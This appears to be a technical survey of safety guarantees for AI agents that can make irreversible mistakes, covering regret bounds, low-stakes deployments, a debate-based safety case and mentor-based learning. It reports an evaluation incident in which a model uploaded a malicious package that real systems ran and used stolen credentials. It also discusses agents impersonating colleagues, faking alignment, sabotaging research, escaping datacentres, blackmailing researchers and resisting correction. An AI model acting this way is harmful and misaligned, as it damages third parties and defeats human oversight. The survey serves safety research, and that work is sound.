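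Restoring an earlier state also fails to help if the agent then repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, tracing each failure to its origin. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was part of a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it.

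They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never changed the name back. Renaming an account is easy to undo, so the environment was communicating in this respect. But the communicating condition requires only that some policy leads back to the earlier state, and this agent wasn't following one. A learner with a regret guarantee would eventually have to correct a mistake like this if it kept losing reward because of it, but this agent had no such guarantee.

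*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one task to the next, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". Snapshots can make much of a software environment communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, but an operator can't assume that a given agent has them.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

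An agent may also be wrong about whether a reset exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet.

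In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company. The package sent that company's login details back to the model, which used them to get into a real database.

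In a simulation, the upload would have done no lasting harm, because the package and the systems that ran it would have existed only for the test. But the internet was real, and 15 systems ran the package. PyPI could delete it, but nobody could undo those runs.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. Its longer assessment, published in September 2026, added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. It found that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

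The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be, but did not significantly change what the model did. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. It is therefore uncertain how far a sincere belief that the internet was not real explains the harm.

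A regret guarantee for learning with resets depends on the resets really happening, whatever the agent has been told. Even some doubt about them should make an agent more careful. At one point in a replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. If attacking a real target would cause a loss of 1,000, a 5% chance that the target is real means an expected loss of 50, which an agent should weigh against the benefit of solving an exercise.

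These tests were unusual because the models had instructions to attack and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, found no other case as serious.

### Why averages mislead

Averages are a poor measure of rare, large losses. An event that happens once in a million calls has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample the size of Anthropic's. If it did appear, it would be one of about 8,000 irreversible calls and would barely change the 0.8% rate, which counts a harmless email the same as the deletion of a company's only database. To protect privacy, the study also left out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, and unusual dangers may be more common among those.

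Averages are harder to forecast from when failures share a cause. The four incidents involved seven test runs, and in four of those runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. The company had the same name as the fictional target, and all four runs had the same accidental internet access. Counting them as four independent failures would overstate how many things had gone wrong. It would also understate the danger of repeating the test, because the next run would probably have attacked the same company.

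*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads, without observing whether agents called them. By this estimate, tools for taking action, as opposed to observing or reasoning, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Financial transactions were among the potentially high-stakes areas that grew fast. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

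People also tend to let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. In the autonomy study, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But an interruption usually comes after the agent has started to act, which is too late if its first action was to send an email. On the public API, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex.

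An operator can measure how often their agent makes mistakes, but the result applies only to the permissions and supervision the agent had at the time. If a maintenance agent has read logs and restarted servers for a year without incident, that is weak evidence about what will happen once it can also issue refunds.

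## Safety arguments that assume no single decision matters much

An operator who doesn't know how often an agent will make a disastrous mistake could deploy it only where no single mistake would be a disaster. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such a deployment *low-stakes*, meaning that people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Among other things, this requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. If an AI system in such a deployment tries, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

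Christiano assumed low stakes in order to split the alignment problem in two. He wanted to work first on how to reward an AI for what people actually want, and leave rare catastrophes for later. He did not claim that the whole world is low-stakes, but if some real deployments are, a regret bound could help show that those deployments are safe.

### The bound and the argument for it

Suppose an AI makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the AI chooses y at step t and an *aligned* model, one that acts as people intend, makes every later decision. Christiano's bound depends on two further numbers:

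- ρ is the most that U_t can differ between any two choices, at any step.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train on the results of a decision before the AI makes the decision k steps later.

Because an aligned model takes over after step t, ρ measures only the damage that good later decisions can't make up for. If the maintenance agent stops a server, the aligned model restarts it, and the loss is a few minutes of service. If the agent erases the only copy of the customer database, the loss is everything the database would have been used for.

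Christiano's goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times

ρk√T.

The argument for this bound has four steps.

1. Let W_t be the expected utility if the AI makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. W_0 is then the utility of an aligned model throughout, W_T is what the AI actually achieves, and the regret is W_0 − W_T. If there are three decisions and the values of W are 30, 29, 29 and 27, the AI loses 1 on its first decision, nothing on its second and 2 on its third.
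2. Each of these losses compares two runs that differ only in who makes a single decision. It therefore equals the difference in U_t between the aligned choice and the AI's choice, and is never more than ρ. A long chain of decisions has become a series of separate ones, each with its own score.
3. After each decision, the developers adjust the model slightly in the direction that would have raised its score. If the adjustments have size η, slow learning costs about 1/η in total, and overreacting to individual cases costs about η per decision, or ηT in total. The sum is smallest when η = 1/√T, where it is 2√T. Multiplying by the size of the scores gives a regret of order ρ√T.
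4. The developers learn about each decision only after a delay, which adds the factor k. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to be much the same.

Step 3 is a theorem if the loss is a *convex* function of the model's adjustable numbers, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural networks have losses with many separate valleys, so for them the bound is a conjecture.

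Christiano gives a heuristic reason to believe it anyway. If training can't find the best network, this should hurt an aligned model about as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted the theory, and that those he knew of in 2021 broadly agreed with it. The swimming agents are a reason for caution, since they could no longer adapt after 20 million steps even though their training continued.

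The proof also assumes a perfect objective. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute U_t, because it may depend on facts that no one will learn for years. He would settle for a model that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people believe at the time.

### A worked example

Suppose the maintenance agent makes 10,000 decisions worth 10 units each, so that 100,000 units are at stake. Let k = 100 and ρ = 1. Without constants, the bound is

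1 × 100 × √10,000 = 10,000,

or 10% of the total. If ρ is 1,000, the bound is 10 million units, a hundred times the total, and it rules out nothing.

The 10% figure would hold even if the agent never learned anything, because 10,000 decisions that can each lose at most 1 unit can't lose more than 10,000 units in total. Christiano's bound is better than this limit only when T is larger than k², which here means more than 10,000 decisions. The table compares both limits with the total value at stake.

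| Most that one decision can lose (ρ) | Limit without learning | Bound, 10,000 decisions | Bound, 1 million | Bound, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 times the total | 100 times | 10 times | 100% |

The factor k is larger than it needs to be for convex losses. With k = 100, developers could run 100 learners in rotation, each making every hundredth decision, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner's regret is then about ρ√(T/k), and their combined regret is about ρ√(kT). With ρ = 1, this is 1% of the total after a million decisions. With ρ = 1,000, it is still ten times the total, so handling delays better does not make the guarantee useful for a high-stakes deployment.

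### How ρ relates to the diameter

Christiano did not connect ρ with the diameter D, but a short calculation does so. Take a communicating MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose the AI makes the worst possible choice, which leads to state B when a good choice would have led to state A. The aligned model that takes over can travel from B to A in at most D steps on average, and it misses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. From A it can do whatever it would have done after the good choice, only later. The lasting cost is therefore at most D. Adding the reward of the step itself gives

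ρ ≤ D + 1.

If rewards have a different range, the right-hand side is multiplied by that range. Replacing D with Bartlett and Tewari's bias span gives a tighter bound, because the span directly measures how much the starting state matters. Boone states the same idea for a finite run, where the best policies in a communicating MDP collect a total reward within one span of g·T from any starting state.

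With ten-minute repairs and ten-second steps, D is 60 and no decision can lose more than about ten minutes of service. With year-long repairs, ρ can be more than 3 million. If the agent can enter a trap, ρ is as large as all the future reward, which is about T at the start of the run. The bound is then about kT√T. This exceeds the total available reward at any T, so the bound is uninformative however long the run is.

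Low stakes and the communicating condition are still different requirements. A mistake that takes a year to repair can occur in a communicating environment, but not in a low-stakes deployment that lasts only a few years. Conversely, if an agent deletes a log file that nobody needs, no policy leads back to the state with the file, but ρ stays small because the deletion does no harm. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also notes that an environment with no way back can have the same best average reward from every state if its rewards are suitable.

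Christiano's bound and UCRL2's both multiply √T by the loss from a bad mistake. But UCRL2's bound also grows with the number of states, because UCRL2 has to learn the long-term effects of its actions from experience. Christiano's learner receives a score that already includes those effects, so someone else must know, or be able to estimate, which decisions lead to lasting damage.

### A safety case for an isolated research agent

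The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked out in detail how low stakes could support a claim that an AI system is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and is somewhat more capable than people.

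The system has two copies. One answers developers' questions and helps them plan research but can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it may use the datacentre in any way for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues imagine that one session replaces one or two weeks of human work.

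The developers train the system by *debate*, in which one model argues for an answer and another looks for weaknesses. In the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, the first model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the second estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides the outcome, which determines both debaters' rewards. The developers hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy even on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

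The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

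The fourth claim contains the low-stakes assumption. Buhl and colleagues find the claim plausible for several reasons. The system can affect the outside world only by persuading people or through what leaves the datacentre. Debate catches many bad actions, and the questions avoid topics on which human judges are likely to be systematically biased. Regular resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate, and the system is not *extremely* superhuman.

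They also cautiously assume that each remaining error is the most harmful action available. They then compare the number of errors with Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage a piece of research. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session with an error rate of 0.1%, which gives about ten errors. If errors were independent, sabotage that required 50 bad actions would be practically impossible. But if a single false result were enough to sabotage the research, the same error rate would give no protection.

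But errors may not be independent. Over 100 such sessions, an average error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 errors. A system that deliberately behaved well in 99 sessions could make all of them in the last one, unless retraining stopped it partway through. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, acknowledges that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur.

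Imperfect training also changes the form of the guarantee. In a version of the argument that measures lost utility, Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second part grows in proportion to T, so regret is no longer sublinear. More experience reduces only the first part. When each decision is worth 10 and ε′ = 1%, the second part allows a negligible loss of 0.01 per decision if ρ = 1, but a loss of 10, the decision's full value, if ρ = 1,000.

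Buhl and colleagues point out that claims 3 and 4 fail when stakes are high. Claim 4 fails by definition, and claim 3 fails because developers can no longer let the system make mistakes and then correct it. They would need to know beforehand that it will behave as well in deployment as in training, and in particular that it isn't pretending to be aligned. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but they hope that earlier systems, in careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe.

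They describe the whole argument as weak with current techniques. One large gap is exploration. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training, so the developers never get the chance to reinforce them. Claim 1 would then be false even if training looked finished. To argue against this, developers would need evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards it could have found. The danger here is that the model explores too little, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent explores too much.

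One idea for high-stakes deployments is to train the system on actions it only proposes. It would generate many candidate actions, and debate would filter out the bad ones before any took effect. This would lower the error rate of the actions it carries out, but Buhl and colleagues don't expect it to fully repair claim 4.

### Engineering low stakes

Some decisions are low-stakes whatever the developers do. For example, a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion from Cursor Tab with one keystroke. The research agent's developers make its decisions low-stakes by using a reset that undoes everything it does inside the datacentre. Even if the agent deleted every file, its successor would start the next session with a fresh copy. In many other deployments, developers can reduce ρ or k by shortening sessions, narrowing permissions and retraining faster.

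An advantage of this approach is that it makes an assumption about the environment instead of the AI's intentions, which engineers can't inspect. They can inspect the environment, but inspection may fail. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the researchers believed they had cut the models off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. Buhl and colleagues accordingly make their low-stakes claim conditional on the datacentre being secure enough. They list escape from the datacentre and interference with the resets as threats. Copies of the same model might even coordinate across resets without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do.

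Perfect isolation would not solve the problem either, because developers run the agent for its output, and resetting the datacentre doesn't erase what they learned from reading its paper. If the paper falsely reports that a safety method works and the company uses that method on its next, more powerful model, that one result could matter enormously. The sketch therefore adds a check in which developers train a model to judge the finished paper, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes every time.

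A paper can also mislead without containing a false statement. Buhl and colleagues worry that many slightly misleading papers could add up to sabotage over a long period. To catch this, the check would have to detect a pattern across papers, and the resets prevent coordination only within the datacentre. The developers can reduce the stakes further, for example by repeating the experiments themselves and trying a new method on a small model first. The effect of one paper therefore depends on the company's procedures as well as the datacentre's isolation.

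The copy that talks to developers needs a separate safety argument, because persuasion is its main means of influence. It might convince a researcher to give it more access, blackmail someone or offer bad advice. Researchers might also rely on it so much that their own judgement gets worse. No one can reset a researcher's memory, and a researcher who grants the system new permissions raises ρ for all its later decisions.

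Continued training can also lower Z, because a more capable agent may discover ways to cause harm with fewer bad actions. An earlier estimate of Z may then be too high, so the developers would have to repeat it as the agent changes.

Estimating ρ is harder than it looks, even for an agent that doesn't change. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a short research note online, calls its definition "a bit subtle". Suppose a catastrophe requires 100 preparations, each harmless alone. If an aligned model takes over after any of the first 99, nothing bad happens, so those decisions cause no loss according to U_t. The hundredth causes the entire loss, so ρ is enormous. An inspector who considered only what the agent could do in one step today would miss this. To establish that stakes are low, the operator has to consider every situation that the agent's earlier decisions could bring about.

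### When correction makes every policy look safe

Another way to make early mistakes matter less is to correct the agent later. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studied an agent whose designers don't yet know which reward function expresses what they want. Turner measures how badly it does by its *proportional regret*:

(best value − agent's value) / (best value − worst value).

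Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If the designers can't rule out either a reward function or its exact opposite, no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below 0.5. For example, a policy with a proportional regret of 0.3 under one of them has 0.7 under the other.

Now suppose that after t steps the designers learn the true reward function and can replace the agent's policy with the best one for it. If the agent can always get back to its starting state within r steps, its proportional regret is at most

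1 − γ^(t+r).

This equals the share of value that a total outage of t + r steps would destroy. It is small if the planning horizon is much longer than t + r, and it falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

Turner proves the corresponding result for γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. In a communicating MDP, *every* policy has exactly zero proportional regret if the designers correct the agent within some finite time. This is because the best long-run average is the same from every state, and rewards before the correction don't affect it.

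The theorem is correct, but its measure ignores all temporary harm. The agent could keep a hospital's servers offline for a year before the correction and still have zero proportional regret. So could a surgical robot that killed all its patients during that year, if its reward depended only on each new patient's survival. Ordinary regret would count the lost reward as a fixed amount, though that amount becomes small relative to a long run. Christiano's bound also counts it, because ρk covers the damage the AI can do before retraining. Zero proportional regret is therefore no evidence that a deployment is safe during its first year.

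Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the agent's expected value as the sum of the reward it collects before the correction and its ability afterwards to achieve whatever goal turns out to be the right one. The first term is multiplied by 1 − γ, so it is zero at γ = 1. The best behaviour before the correction is then just to keep options open.

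Turner and colleagues tested a method that makes an agent cautious by penalising it for changing how well it could pursue 20 randomly chosen goals. In one small simulated world, an ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved. The cautious agent scored higher there on 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In another world, where the harm was bumping into a passer-by, it scored higher on only 493. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differed, but one plausible explanation is that bumping into someone leaves most future options open. When the score explicitly penalised these two harms, the cautious agent did much better in both worlds.

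The zero-regret theorem also needs strong assumptions. Turner calls the assumption that designers can install any policy they like "optimistic", because a real agent might resist correction or move out of reach. He argues in much of the same thesis that agents pursuing most goals have an incentive to avoid being switched off. In a non-communicating environment, even perfect correction may come too late. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, for example, the agent's first move leads permanently to one of two states, and if the designers don't know which is better, either choice may be the worst possible.

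### Harm in many small steps

Christiano warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be very dangerous. Suppose laws, bureaucracy and technical safeguards prevented any AI from changing anything important quickly, and every large change took thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people didn't understand what the steps were leading to, their situation could steadily get worse without any sudden takeover.

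If each of 1,000 decisions permanently removes 0.1% of the remaining value, no single one matters much, but only 37% of the value is left at the end. With a perfect objective, retraining would stop this early, because each harmful decision would receive a slightly lower score. If the overseers can't recognise the harm, they give these decisions top scores, and retraining makes them more common. Regret measured by those scores could stay close to zero throughout.

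## Guarantees that allow for irreversible mistakes

If an operator can't count on every mistake being reversible and can't make the deployment low-stakes, a guarantee has to rest on some other assumption. One option is for the agent to learn to undo its own mistakes. Shaik and Venkataraman tested several such methods in their simulated robot tasks, along with methods designed to respect safety limits. As they made the environment less reversible, every method without resets fell into the trap more often. A learned recovery policy worked while the robot was strong enough to get out, but failed once the trap pulled harder than the robot could push, because there was no longer any escape to learn.

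Guarantees that allow for irreversible mistakes assume either that the agent has a mentor who knows safe actions or that doing nothing is an option and never causes harm.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that has a finite list of N candidate MDPs, one of which is the real environment. At each step the agent either acts itself or *delegates*, letting an advisor pick the action while it watches. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that enters a trap, and must take the best long-term action with probability above some fixed ε. The second condition is mild, since an advisor who makes a mediocre but safe choice 98 times out of 100 can meet it with ε = 0.01.

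Each candidate also includes a description of how the advisor would behave if that candidate were true. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent draws a candidate at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows that candidate's best policy for a fixed stretch of time.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining candidates. If the advisor would never take this action here according to any one of them, the agent delegates.
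3. It updates its beliefs and drops any candidate that has become very improbable.

Suppose the maintenance agent has to run script A or script B, and one of them erases the database. It draws the candidate in which A erases the database, so it plans to run B. In the other candidate, B erases the database and the advisor would never run it, so the agent delegates. The advisor runs B, which rules out the other candidate. The agent has learned which script is safe from one delegation, and it could not have learned this safely by itself.

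Delegations stay rare because the agent delegates only when it is unsure what the advisor might do. The advisor's actions then tend to reveal which candidate is true, and the agent needs only limited information to identify one of N candidates.

With a planning horizon of H steps, total regret grows as H to the power 3/4 and the number of delegations as H to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent loses an average of 0.03 per step and delegates about 32 times. The bound compares the agent with the best policy, so the agent can do far better than its advisor.

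The constants are large, though. They include the factor

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t, which is closely related to the bias span, measures how much a non-fatal mistake can cost. With N = 10, ε = 0.1, A = 5 and t = 60, the guaranteed average loss falls to 0.1 only for a horizon of about 20 trillion steps. At ten seconds a step, that is about 7 million years, and this figure still leaves out one constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

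An earlier version of the result, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), may not cover traps. One of its proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start, since one can discard any others. Michael Cohen, who worked on the destruction theorem, commented that this might leave only a single state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, which have no traps. The post has no reply to the comment.

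By definition, a state is reachable if the agent can get to it from the start, whether or not it can get back. The agent can reach the state in which the database is gone, so the model keeps that state even though no policy leads out of it. The proof discards only states that the agent could never enter, like the 100 impossible states of the taxi problem. In a communicating MDP, no action lowers the best long-run value, so requiring the advisor to avoid traps would exclude nothing. Kosoy also stated in 2019 that the bound does not assume an environment without traps.

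### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for all computable environments, a much broader class than a finite list of finite MDPs. They had shown that an agent that explores this class thoroughly ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor. The rest of the time, it follows the plan that looks best under its current beliefs.

Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Let G(m, k) be the information that it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions. The probability of deferring is

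Σ over m ≥ 1 of Σ over k from 0 to m − 1 of min(1, η·G(m, k)/m) / (m²(m + 1)),

where η sets how eager the agent is to explore. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. Including the earlier estimates keeps the probability up for long enough that the mentor has a chance to finish a demonstration of m steps.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of deferring stayed above some fixed level, it would eventually exceed that amount, so the probability must go to zero. By then Mentee can predict the results of following the mentor, and it would change its own plans if they earned less. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's.

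This guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from wherever Mentee has ended up. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still enter a trap while following a plan it wrongly rates as good.

They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

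Mentee beat its mentor by returning to dispensers that the mentor found only by chance. Its advantage over the other three agents is less informative, because they had no mentor. The experiment shows the value of a mentor who knows every trap, but it doesn't test whether Mentee's rule for deferring is better than a simpler one.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the danger in Mentee's own plans by making the agent pessimistic about anything new. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unprecedented action and, as far as it can tell, much to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent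 can learn from them.

The agent provably does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. This guarantee too is measured from the agent's own position. But there is also a safety theorem. Suppose a program of K bits can recognise some event, such as "the agent has run the erase command". If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own plans never cause that event before a mentor has caused it. So if the mentors never erase the database, the agent won't either.

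The agent can depend heavily on its mentor. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of at least 10³⁰, and the proven limit on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L, so the limit is extremely large for such events. The random handovers also become rare only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps, the agent has a 1% chance of starting one at each step it controls, and each lasts about 230 steps. A mentor would therefore still be acting about 70% of the time.

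Like Mentee, the ideal agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never produce an excellent result that is beyond all the mentors. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentors might be unable to stop.

### Learning from similar situations

Plaut and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) return to the stricter kind of regret. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each run separately for T steps, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. The environment may be any multichain MDP that meets their assumptions, including one with traps and infinitely many states. The agent never observes rewards and learns only by asking the mentor what to do, but its regret and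 its number of questions both grow sublinearly in T.

Infinitely many states make the problem harder because the agent can't ask once in every state. Maillard and colleagues assumed finitely many states for an earlier algorithm, which requests trial runs from the current state. Its regret bound also includes a measure of how bad irreversible actions can be, and the bound can become linear when they are bad enough. Kosoy also assumed finitely many states.

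The replacement for asking everywhere is *local generalisation*. If s and s′ are two states and π^m is the mentor's policy, then doing in s what the mentor would do in s′ must have nearly the same result as doing the right thing in s:

‖P(s, π^m(s)) − P(s, π^m(s′))‖ ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

P gives the probabilities of the next state, and the left side is the largest difference in the probability of any event. L is now a constant that limits how fast results can change. If the mentor restarts a server whose memory is 91% full, restarting one at 92% should be about as safe. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually mean similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the description of the state would have to place the two spots far apart.

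A mentor and local generalisation are not enough for a guarantee. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The agent must therefore know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's.

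One version of the theorem requires that a good learner, told the right answer after each prediction, can predict the mentor's actions with at most d mistakes, even if an adversary picks the states. The class of rules "restart the server when its load passes some threshold" doesn't meet this requirement, because the adversary can force mistakes without limit by picking loads closer and closer to the threshold. A second version covers such classes but assumes that the states are partly random.

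The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through three reductions. Each reduction uses a solution to an easier problem to solve a harder one. The numbers below are for T = 1 million, a one-dimensional state space, d = 1 and L = 1, with constants left out.

1. **Asking less often.** The ordinary algorithm expects the mentor's answer at every step. The agent instead asks at random on about 31,600 of the million steps and learns only from those. Since it gets an answer on one step in 32, it may make 32 times as many mistakes, which is 32 in all.
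2. **Making each mistake small.** Before acting, the agent looks for a similar state, within a distance of 0.001, in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If it finds none, it asks. By local generalisation, each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe. The 32 mistakes together add about 0.03.
3. **From safety to reward.** A catastrophe can cost at most all the reward of the run, which is a million. A chance of 0.03 therefore costs about 31,600 in expected reward, or 0.03 per step.

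The second reduction has to limit the *total* chance of catastrophe, because small risks add up over a long run. In this proof, the total goes to zero as T grows, because an agent set up for a longer run uses a stricter standard of similarity from the beginning. The risk doesn't necessarily disappear during a run.

The third reduction needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts by considering the reward the mentor would get in the agent's states. The first part is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the second is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same states. Bounding the first part takes most of the effort because it contains all the lasting damage.

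In a state space of n dimensions, regret and the number of questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent comes from the same steps. The agent asks T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times, so it makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. It treats two states as similar if they are within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying the number of mistakes by this distance gives a total risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is also the average regret per step.

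| Dimensions | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 0.1 | Time at ten seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 1 million | 116 days |
| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 1 trillion | 317,000 years |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁵ years |

The third column also gives the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. With ten dimensions, it would still ask on about half of its steps after a million steps, and describing a company's servers would take many more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

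The bound is so slow because examples have to cover a space of many dimensions. Traps make a mentor necessary, but they don't cause the slowness. An earlier result for infinite state spaces has exactly the same exponent, even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Doing nothing as the safe option

A mentor isn't always available, and a company may run too many agents for people to supervise each one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut, October 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. If the maintenance agent receives a stream of unrelated repair requests, for each one it can run its usual procedure, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or do nothing, which always earns 0. The procedure works well on a familiar kind of request, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that kind of request.

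The paper proves two impossibility results. The first concerns agents that try the procedure on their first request, whatever it is. Suppose very unfamiliar requests are rare but so extreme that the average distance is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, the expected loss from the first attempt alone is infinite. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once have this problem.

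The second result shows a limit to what caution can achieve. Suppose every request lies at distance T. In one possible world the procedure still earns 1 at that distance, and in another it earns 1 − LT. An agent that never tries the procedure loses T in the good world, while an agent that tries it even once loses LT − 1 in the bad one. Regret is therefore linear in at least one of the two worlds, as in the Heaven-or-Hell problem.

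The positive result requires requests to arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The agent abstains on any request farther away than ln T, which is about 14 for a million requests. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and runs the procedure in each cube until it has good evidence that the result there is harmful. Leaving out constants, its regret is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T·q,

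where q is the share of requests that lie outside the region. This share goes to zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear. Even with one dimension and q = 0, however, the average falls to 0.1 only after about 350 billion requests.

The agent can explore inside the region because a mistake there loses at most about L·ln T, which it can make up for on later requests. According to the paper, no mistake in this model is irreparable for every T. For example, a loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 requests but hardly matters in a run of a million. The result therefore covers mistakes that cause very large losses, but not traps in Kosoy's sense.

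### Testing the replacement assumptions

| Guarantee | Environment | What keeps the agent safe | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | One of a finite list of finite MDPs | An advisor who avoids every trap and sometimes takes the best action | Best policy, from the start |
| Mentee | Any computable environment | A mentor who explores safely | Mentor, from the agent's current position |
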